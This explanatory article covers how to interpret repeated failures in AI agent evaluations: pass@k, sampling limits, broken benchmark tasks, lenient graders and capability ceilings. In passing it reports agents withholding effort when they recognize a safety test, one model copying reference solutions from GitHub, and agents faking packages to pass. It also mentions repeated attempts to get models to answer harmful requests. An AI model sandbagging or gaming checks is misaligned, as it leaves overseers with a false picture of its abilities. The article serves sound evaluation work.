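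A smooth prior also can't lead to the conclusion that p is exactly 0, since it gives that single value no weight. An evaluator could give it some, say a 50% chance that p = 0 and a 50% chance that the agent can sometimes do the task. Everything then depends on how often "sometimes" is:

| If the agent can do the task, p is | Probability that p = 0 after 64 failures |
|---|---|
| equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 98.5% |
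| 1% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 50.2% |

Sixty-four failures in a row are good evidence that an agent does not succeed often, but almost no evidence about whether it succeeds once in ten thousand runs.

### What does it mean that an agent cannot do a task?

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of tasks for which pass@k is above zero in the limit of endless sampling, which means all tasks with p > 0. One genuine success proves that a task is inside the boundary, but a task can fail any number of runs and still be inside. Since Zhai and colleagues could only use a finite number of runs, they counted a task as outside when 64 runs had failed.

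The definition has a more basic problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Monkeys* that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence some probability would solve everything. The title refers to the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever would eventually type any given text. Language models meet the condition when the software samples from all tokens at a temperature above zero, because every token, and therefore every finite sequence, then has a probability above zero.

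Taken literally, the capability boundary includes almost everything. A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 100-token solution about once in 10^470 attempts. Its p is positive, so by the definition it can solve the task. An agent that never opens a file containing a 20-digit password could still guess it, with odds of about one in 10^20. Brown and colleagues add that repeated sampling is only practical within a feasible budget. Eight Pythia models solved none of their competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, which Brown and colleagues attribute to too little code in the training data. Nobody would say those models can solve the problems just because some correct program had a tiny but positive probability.

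### When the sampler makes success impossible

Many evaluations don't sample from all tokens. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95. The p in the name is this threshold, not the success probability. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) gives the formula, which sets the probability of every other token to exactly 0 and rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens to add up to 1.

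The discarded tokens aren't always bad ones. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of a text that begins "My name". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is" as the next word. A threshold of 0.95 discards every other word, so the model can never continue with "was". If every correct solution to a task needs a discarded token somewhere, p is exactly zero, and no number of samples will produce a success. Greedy decoding, the same as a temperature of zero, leaves only one path, apart from small numerical differences between runs, and every solution off that path has a probability of zero.

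In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often human writers choose words that such rules would exclude. They checked each token in books, news reports and Wikipedia articles against the predictions of five open models. Top-p sampling excluded 8% of the human choices at a threshold of 0.9 and 3.9% at 0.95. Keeping only the ten most probable tokens excluded 18%.

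These figures show that what a model can produce depends on the sampling rule as well as the model. They don't show how many tasks become unsolvable, because a task usually has many correct solutions and an agent needs only one that the sampler allows. Code may also be more predictable than prose. Chen and colleagues used a top-p threshold of 0.95 throughout their Codex experiments, so even the original pass@k scores describe a model that couldn't choose its least likely tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that the default settings of text-generation software can exclude more tokens than the researcher intended.

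Turning truncation off makes every solution possible again, but it can lower the success rate. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one run, and sampling a very unlikely one may spoil a run that was going well.

### Saying "cannot" at a stated budget

With full sampling, almost every task lies inside the boundary, and with truncation the answer can depend on a software setting. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, avoid both problems by counting a question as accessible only if the model's success probability exceeds a threshold ε, set above zero, under a stated sampling procedure. They call many correct answers below that threshold "effectively invisible". Evaluators can test whether a task falls below such a threshold. After 8,192 failures and no successes, for example, the 95% upper limit on p is 0.037%.

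Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, also use a threshold but draw a stronger conclusion. If a model fails a problem 128 times, they use the rule of three to put its success probability below about 2.3%, and they treat the model as incapable of solving the problem. But a model at that limit would solve it about once in 43 attempts. In the paper's own example, a model solves each of five steps 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues say that this results in no successes in 128 attempts, but the chance of at least one is 27%, and it rises to 91% in 1,000 attempts. They acknowledge that the zero masks the model's underlying potential. Their threshold reasonably defines what a model can do in a small number of attempts, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the skills.

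A useful claim that an agent can't do a task therefore has to include the budget, the sampler and the harness. An evaluator could write that an agent failed 300 independent runs at temperature 1 without truncation, with a given set of tools and at most 100 rounds per run, so its success probability under these conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. A success with better tools or longer runs wouldn't contradict this, because it would come from a different setup.

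### Six reasons for a zero

The limit on p says how rare success must be, but not why. There are at least six possible explanations, which call for different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Success is rare | More runs under the same conditions produce a success, or the agent completes every part of the task in some run but never all parts in one run |
| The budget is too small | Failed runs reach the limit while still making progress, and a higher limit produces successes |
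| The task or grader is faulty | The grader rejects a reference solution, or the task leaves out information that the agent needs |
| Elicitation is weak | The same model succeeds with a clearer prompt, better tools or another harness, without being given the solution |
| The agent withholds effort | It refuses, stops early, or does much worse when the prompt suggests that success will have consequences |
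| The agent lacks the ability | It keeps failing one necessary step, even when it gets that step alone with ample budget and help, and the evaluator has ruled out the other causes |

A row of failures can have several causes at once. If an agent finds a correct solution in 2% of its runs and the grader wrongly rejects half of those, p is 1%, and a row of 64 runs will have no successes more than half the time.

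Withheld effort is especially hard to detect by sampling. An agent that fails on purpose, perhaps because it recognizes a safety test, may fail every run, which makes its results look the same as those of an agent that can't do the task. Changing the agent's incentives might distinguish the two, and so might a little fine-tuning on correct solutions, although fine-tuning could also teach the agent an ability it didn't have before.

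No test can directly show that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators can only make this more plausible by ruling out other explanations, and someone can always propose a prompt or method they haven't tried. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) illustrates this with mathematics questions that a model had failed in six ordinary attempts. Six failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 39%, so some of these questions may not have been very hard. When the researchers altered the model's internal activations, it solved between 12% and 34% of the questions in eight further attempts. According to the paper, the rest may be genuinely hard or may need a kind of variation that the experiment didn't include.

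A single success is much easier to interpret, if the grader is right. Wu and colleagues warn that even rare grading errors matter in very large samples. If a grader wrongly accepts one failed run in 10,000, then 10,000 failed runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Evaluators should therefore read the run before concluding that the agent can do the task.

When every run has failed, making more runs is rarely the best first step. If the grader rejects every correct answer, the new runs will fail too. Going from 64 runs to 299 at $10 per run costs another $2,350, while running the grader on a reference solution costs almost nothing.

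## Could the task or its grading be at fault?

When a frontier model scores 0% on a task over many runs, such as a hundred, Anthropic considers this "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". A faulty grader can fail correct work, producing zeros that don't reflect the agent's ability. It can also pass a run that didn't solve the task, and one such mistake is enough to make pass@k count an unsolved task as solved.

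### When correct work fails

Some faults are trivial. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, and Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. Fixing the bugs and using a less restrictive harness raised the score to 95%, though the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

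A larger audit appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

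| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task with narrow tests asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem using a function with a different name fails at the import, before any test runs. In a task with wide tests, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one of them and the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug correctly and still failed.

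The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of them were never solved in the 64 runs. But the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left only about 95 tasks unsolved, so broken tasks could explain many of those failures.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249 in a separate review.

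Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though its creators had reviewed and attacked the tasks before release. In 16 of them the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had broken because software packages or web pages changed after release, and eight had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one fault.) Three of the 28 had a success rate of zero across all the agents tested:

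| Task | Success rate before repair | After repair | What the maintainers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53.3% | Instructions and tests |
| install-windows-3.11 | 0% | 23.3% | Instructions and tests |
| filter-js-from-html | 0% | 6.7% | Instructions, time and memory |

Agents that use a browser or desktop face similar problems. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 of those 23 runs, the agent had done the task but the grader marked it as failed. In the other seven, the task was broken. One task involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and in another run the agent met a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots.

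### Why zeros tend to collect broken tasks

An agent can fail a broken task in every run, but it will occasionally solve a task that is sound but difficult. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and can't be solved, another 10% are difficult tasks that the agent solves on average once in 50 runs each, and the agent solves the rest half the time. After 64 runs per task, it will have solved nearly all of the easier tasks and about 73% of the difficult ones. Broken tasks will then make up about 65% of the unsolved tasks.

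This depends on how many tasks are truly too hard for the agent. If another 10% of the benchmark is impossible for it, the broken tasks' share of the zeros drops to 28%. Anthropic's rule is therefore more plausible for a frontier model on ordinary software tasks than for a small model, or for any model on problems that experts can't solve.

### Checking a task step by step

An evaluator can start by running the reference solution through the grader, in the same environment and with the same limits that the agent had. An empty solution should also be run, and should fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both results for all 642 tasks in its repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. This check catches missing files, changed packages and limits that are too tight. Buchanan and colleagues used it to find tasks that had broken since release, because cheaper AI reviewers often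 disagreed about which ones had. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results only for the 484 of 500 tasks that Epoch AI has validated on its own computers.

However, a reference solution will usually pass narrow tests, because the programmer wrote the tests to go with it. The reference fix in the diagram task, for example, contains a function called `get_annotation`. To find such faults, someone who has seen neither the solution nor the tests should attempt the task from the instructions alone. Whenever Dan and colleagues edited the instructions of a flagged task, they had a second engineer do this, and kept the edit only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Anthropic similarly suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes, and should be able to pass the task themselves. This takes a lot of work, and the 23 engineers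 who worked on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours on it.

Next, the evaluator reads the failed runs to find which check failed and asks whether the agent could have known about it. Under the guidelines in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a task is faulty if most reasonable readings of the instructions lead to solutions that the tests reject, and an incomplete solution isn't automatically the agent's fault. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. Two setups reported "Sample.app", as the instructions suggested, but the test expected "Sample". By reading failed runs, Dan and colleagues flagged 39 tasks that they had missed when they only compared the instructions with the tests and the reference solution.

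Even on the repaired Terminal-Bench, over half of the failed runs hit the time limit. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, few runs timed out, except those of the small Qwen models. Most of the remaining failures therefore need another explanation.

Finally, the evaluator can compare several models. If another model solves the task in the same environment, the task is probably sound. If every model fails the same check, the check is worth examining, but it may still be correct. In the *Bank-World* task where all 32 runs failed a check on available money, the agent had made a real mistake in the one run that Rupawalla traced.

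Another model's success can also make an unfair task look fair, if that model saw information about the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was fixing.

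AI reviewers can speed up this work, but people need to confirm the problems these reviewers flag. In Terminal-Bench, the maintainers repaired 57% of the tasks that AI reviewers flagged, and the reviewers missed 29% of the repaired tasks.

### Changing the instructions or the tests

When a task's instructions and tests disagree, researchers can change either one. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, arguing that adding the grader's requirement to the instructions gives away part of the answer. Dan and colleagues instead changed the instructions, because loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. When the tests themselves were at fault, they usually removed the task.

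Changing the tests for a zero-success task has a practical advantage over changing the instructions, because the evaluator can regrade the old runs. If some of them now pass, the agent could already do the task. After a change to the instructions, the agent has to try again, and a success may partly reflect the extra help. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. That is strong evidence that the old instructions were holding agents back, but it doesn't show how hard the tasks are without the added detail.

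### When a guess counts as a success

The opposite error, passing a run that didn't solve the task, becomes more likely as k grows. Suppose the answer to a question is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model picks one at random each time. Its success probability is 0.001, so

pass@1000 = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The score is below 100% because random picks repeat. With a thousand attempts at each of 30 such questions, the guesser would solve about 19. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, have this form.

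Real models can guess better than this. A model that narrows the answer to 50 candidates and picks among them at random has a pass@64 of 73%. The 2025 paper *Beyond Pass@k* reports an extreme case with a set of probability questions whose correct answers took only 30 different values. A model with no special training for these questions reached a pass@k of 1 when given 8,192 attempts at each.

One response is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, to measure reasoning rather than repeated guessing. But a small k also hides rare, genuine successes. A model that properly solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 32 attempts.

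### Cover@τ

*Beyond Pass@k* proposes requiring a minimum success rate instead. Its metric, Cover@τ, is the share of tasks that a model solves with a single-run probability of at least τ. This is G(τ) from the first section, and pass@k is a weighted average of it. The random guesser from the example has a pass@1000 of 63% but a Cover@0.01 of zero, because its single-run success rate never exceeds 0.1% on any task.

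The weights come from the formula for a single task, since 1 − (1 − p)^k is the area under the curve k(1 − τ)^(k−1) between τ = 0 and τ = p. At k = 1 every weight is 1, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is also at least as high for every k, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the first section's example, the model that solves every task half the time has a higher pass@k at every k above 1 than the model that always solves half the tasks. But at a threshold of 0.8, the first model covers no tasks and the second covers half.

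The paper tested the metric on versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with different reinforcement learning methods, as part of a debate over whether such training gives models new abilities. These are four of the six versions on a set of integration problems, a type they had not trained on:

| Version | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
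| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Before training | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |

GRPO led on pass@1 and at the low threshold but came third at the high one. On a second group of tasks, KL-Cov came first on every measure, and only the order of the other methods changed. The untrained model did best on one set of probability questions when k was very large, but it dropped sharply once the threshold reached just 0.025.

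Cover@τ filters out correct guesses because they are rare, so it also filters out rare ability. A model that finds a proof-like solution once in 200 attempts falls below a threshold of 0.01, just as the guesser does. The threshold also has to be higher than the guessing rate, which is 3.3% when there are 30 equally likely answers.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

To tell a rare solution from a lucky guess, someone has to check how the model reached its answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a metric that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning written before it, the chain of thought (CoT), are correct. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, with c counting only these attempts. If 3 of 64 attempts reach the right answer but only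 one has correct reasoning, the estimated pass@8 is 33% and the CoT-Pass@8 is 12.5%.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each one several times. They compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per question. On ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The gap was smaller on two easier problem sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

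Wen and colleagues admit that the judge is "not infallible", and a later test suggests this is a serious weakness. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, but kept the final answer. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. Two of the judges mostly rejected solutions with a wrong final answer, but pass@k already excludes those.

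The damaged solutions were still mostly sound, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a judge would approve a pure guess. But even a small error rate adds up over many samples. If a judge approves one in ten lucky guesses, the random guesser from the example has a CoT-Pass@1000 of about 10%.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for older models and 4.1 for newer ones. Newer models may guess less, but the judges are so lenient that a small gap is weak evidence of good reasoning.

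### Weak tests and shortcuts

Guessing matters much less when the agent has to change a file or a database. A working fix for the login bug could take hundreds of tokens, and random typing would almost never produce one. Guessing still matters when a run ends in a short answer, particularly if the harness accepts many answers per run. With the 999 submissions that McFadyen and colleagues allowed, an agent could try almost every number from 0 to 999 in a single run. Some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, require answers too large or complicated to guess.

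For most agent tasks, weak tests are the bigger danger. If the tests for the login bug only try empty passwords, an agent could pass by blocking every login. Dan and colleagues found an example in a task to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

*Veritas* (2026) describes how to find such gaps systematically by removing one block of changes from the reference solution and checking whether it still passes. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the incomplete solution got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. Graders that use a language model can also be inconsistent. On another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the verdict on 72 of 500 tasks changed when the judge graded the same input again. An agent that makes many runs therefore has many chances to get a lenient verdict.

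Agents can also pass without doing the work. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with internet access had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Other agents couldn't download a package they needed, so they made a fake version of it. Their solutions passed in the environment where they had worked but failed in a clean copy.

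Cover@τ doesn't help here, because an agent that knows a shortcut may use it in nearly every run. Over many runs, a rare shortcut can produce a false success, just as a rare grading error can. Evaluators can make this less likely by blocking internet access and grading each solution in a fresh environment. Submitted code that fakes a result and solutions that the model remembers from training can still pass, so someone has to read the successful run.

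## How many unsolved tasks yield to more attempts, and can this be predicted?

If an agent has never solved a task, and the task and its grader are sound, an evaluator can make more runs. In 2024 Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps. They sampled 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in four sets: school mathematics, harder mathematics (MATH), theorems written for a proof checker, and competitive programming (CodeContests). In a fifth test, they ran an agent 250 times on each software bug in SWE-bench Lite. The agent was the coding model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with tools for navigating and editing files.

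| Model | Tasks | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 runs) |

In 250 runs, a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best agent of the time, which combined two stronger models and solved 43% in a single run. Five runs of the DeepSeek model also cost less than one run of GPT-4o in the same harness ($10.80 versus $39) and solved more of the bugs (29.6% versus 24%).

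Gemma solved problems in an average of 0.02% of attempts, but its success rate varied widely between problems. If every problem had that average rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them instead of 7.1%. A few problems must have accounted for most of the successes, while most of the others had success rates far below the average.

Newer agents fix far more of these bugs in a single run, but the way coverage grew with the number of attempts led to a useful theory.

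### Why extra attempts help less and less

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows the curve exp(−a·k^(−b)), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. When coverage is high, the share of unsolved tasks is close to the power law a·k^(−b). If b = 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many tasks unsolved. The fit was loose in places, especially for the theorems.

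A power law is surprising here because the chance that a single task remains unsolved after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed Pythia's attempts at 128 MATH problems and repeated attempts to make commercial models answer 159 harmful requests. They found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each task, but for most models the average across tasks followed a power law.

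The share of tasks left unsolved after k attempts depends on how many tasks have a success rate per attempt, p, below about 1/k. The model will have solved nearly all tasks with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it. If a benchmark contains some tasks with p near 1%, fewer near 0.1% and fewer still near 0.01%, each increase in k lets the model solve a new group of harder tasks.

To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across the tasks. Suppose that close to zero it behaves like A·p^(α−1), where A and α are positive constants. A smaller α means that more of the tasks are extremely hard. The share of tasks left unsolved after k attempts is

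1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

When k is large, only very small values of p contribute, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The integral becomes

A ∫ p^(α−1) e^(−kp) dp,

and substituting u = kp turns it into

A · k^(−α) ∫ u^(α−1) e^(−u) du = A · Γ(α) · k^(−α).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which is defined by this last integral.

For a numerical case, take α = 1/2 and A = 1/2, so that f(p) = 1/(2√p) for p between 0 and 1. The share of tasks with a success probability below x is then √x. So 10% of the tasks have a p below 1%, and 1% have a p below 0.01%. Since Γ(1/2) = √π ≈ 1.77, the formula gives an unsolved share of about 0.886/√k. The average success probability is 1/3, so the last column shows a benchmark on which every task has p = 1/3:

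| Attempts | Unsolved (exact) | Unsolved (formula) | Unsolved if every p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 88.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 28.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.9% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% | practically 0 |

The formula is inaccurate for one attempt but very accurate for a hundred. It also implies that each doubling of k solves the same share of the remaining tasks, 29% in this case.

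Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law at large k, the density near zero must have this form. They used this result to explain why Llama 3 8B's failure rate fell faster than any power law when researchers repeatedly tried to make it answer the harmful requests. Every request had succeeded at least once within the budget, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the decline in the average.

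### Predicting pass@k from a small sample

If the density near zero determines pass@k at large k, an evaluator might estimate that density from a few attempts per task and use it to calculate pass@k. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) set out to predict pass@k for k up to about 1,000 from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem.

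The most common method had been to estimate pass@k for small values of k, plot the results on logarithmic scales, and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan and colleagues identify several flaws in this method. The line fit ignores that the estimates have related errors, because they come from the same attempts, and that some are noisier than others. Some benchmarks don't follow a power law. On others, the power law may appear only at larger values of k than the evaluator has reached.

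The last flaw can cause large errors. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. It drops from 95% after one attempt to 13% after ten, mostly because the first term shrinks. A power law through these two points predicts that 0.24% of the tasks will be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, more than ten times as high, because the second term shrinks slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the unsolved share.

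Schaeffer and colleagues had already tried sorting problems into bins by observed success rate and fitting a distribution to the number in each bin. On simulated data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the straight-line fit. But Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning distorts the result. When they simulated problems with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fitted distribution contained too many very hard problems.

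Their own predictor works directly with the number of successes and attempts on each problem:

1. Assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero this has the same form as the density in the derivation above.
2. For any α and β, calculate how likely the observed counts are. The number of successes on a problem follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines the uncertainty about p with the luck of the attempts.
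3. Choose the α and β that make the counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the resulting distribution.

The method uses counts instead of rates, so zero successes in 500 attempts affect the prediction more than zero in five. Kazdan and colleagues measured the mean squared error of the predictions against pass@k values from a separate set of 10,000 attempts per problem. The beta-binomial predictor did at least as well as the earlier methods for every model, budget and value of k they tested.

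They also changed how attempts are divided among problems. Their rule gives the next attempt to the problem that looks hardest so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of attempts for a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For predicting pass@100, this means giving a problem with p = 0.5% almost 5,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 10%, which a hundred attempts would almost certainly solve.

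In simulations, the rule helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the rule's benefit from the benefit of the better fit. At $10 per agent run, avoiding unnecessary runs on easy tasks could still save a lot of money. The method requires independent attempts with a fixed success probability p, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures.

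### Impossible tasks and nearly impossible ones

Kazdan and colleagues assume that every task's success probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so their predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows, even if a third of the tasks are broken. The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted also approaches 100%, so neither method can show whether a benchmark has a lower ceiling.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 80 tasks in a 100-task benchmark. On each of the other 20, its chance is either zero or one in 100,000. The evaluator runs each task 64 times, which gives 1,280 runs on the 20 hard tasks. Even if the agent can solve them, the chance of seeing any success in those runs is only 1.3%, so the results will almost always look the same either way. But with a million runs per task, the agent would solve practically the whole benchmark if its chance on the hard tasks is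 one in 100,000, and only 80% of it if that chance is zero.

An evaluator could add a separate group of impossible tasks to the model and estimate its size. The estimate would depend on the model's assumptions about tasks with very small p, which the data don't cover. In this example, the results fit any number of impossible tasks from 0 to 20.

The method fails if a model has no successes on any task. Pythia, for example, had none on CodeContests, so the likelihood of its counts keeps rising as α shrinks towards zero, and in that limit the predicted pass@k is zero at every k. A few successes would be enough to start estimating how hard the remaining problems are.

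### GPT-5 and the FrontierMath ceiling

A well-documented attempt to find one model's ceiling comes from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Its Tiers 1–3, with 290 private problems, range from undergraduate level to early research, and Tier 4 consists of research problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave the results of 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3:

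| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of all 290 | Share of the unsolved problems that the next doubling solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 8% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 7% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 5% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 4% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 3% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | |

The last column would be constant under a pure power law. Here it falls steadily, as it would if many of the problems had a success probability at or very near zero.

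Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less to coverage than the doubling before. If this continued, going to 64 runs would add another 0.5 points and further runs would add nothing, so Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's ceiling at below 50%. If each gain is instead about 73% of the one before, which also roughly fits the data, coverage levels off at about 50%. Epoch AI acknowledges that coverage could also keep growing without limit, but very slowly.

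Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. It solved none. If its success probability on all ten were 1%, the chance of a thousand failures in a row would be about one in 23,000. At 0.01%, it would be 90%. GPT-5 is therefore very unlikely to solve most such problems with a hundred more attempts, but the test doesn't rule out much lower success probabilities.

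Epoch AI gives an example of such a problem. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each one right half the time. It would then solve the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Each of the ten problems received 132 attempts in total, which would give GPT-5 only a 12% chance of solving this one. Epoch AI would still describe a problem like this as within GPT-5's reach.

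Epoch AI then combined these results with another 95 runs by various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of these models with web search, so the difference may come from its tools.

The estimate for all models of the time was much rougher. Epoch AI added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and assumed that the other models together could add 6 more. This gave a cap of 70%, which it described as guesswork. Epoch AI also assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, which left about 20% that were sound but that these models could not solve.

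The assumed share of faulty problems was far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June changed 135 problems across all four tiers and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark.

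In October 2025, 125 of the 290 problems had no successes. If a third of the 290 were fatally flawed and models rarely got credit for those, about 97 of the 125 would be flawed problems, and most of the apparent ceiling would come from the benchmark rather than the models.

### What later models solved

By March 2026, a newer model had passed GPT-5's estimated ceiling in a single run. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 50% on the same 290 problems, before the corrections. The October estimate was only about GPT-5, so this score doesn't contradict it. GPT-5.4 Pro may not have solved any new problems, since earlier models had together solved 57% at least once, and greater reliability on those problems could account for the whole score.

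The records for Tier 4 are more informative, because Epoch AI kept track of problems that no model had solved before. The first version had 48 private problems:

| Date | Latest model to solve a new problem | Problems solved by any model in any run |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 17 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 20 of 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41 of 41 |

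In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of three models with large computing budgets, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six, so its total was eight. One of the eight was a problem that no other model had solved. GPT-5 Pro solved it in both runs, so for this model it was not a rare success.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a larger step. In one run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including 11 of the 13 that earlier models had solved at least once. This supports Epoch AI's view that a rare success today makes a reliable one more likely in future models. But the other four problems, over a quarter of its successes, had not been solved in any earlier run.

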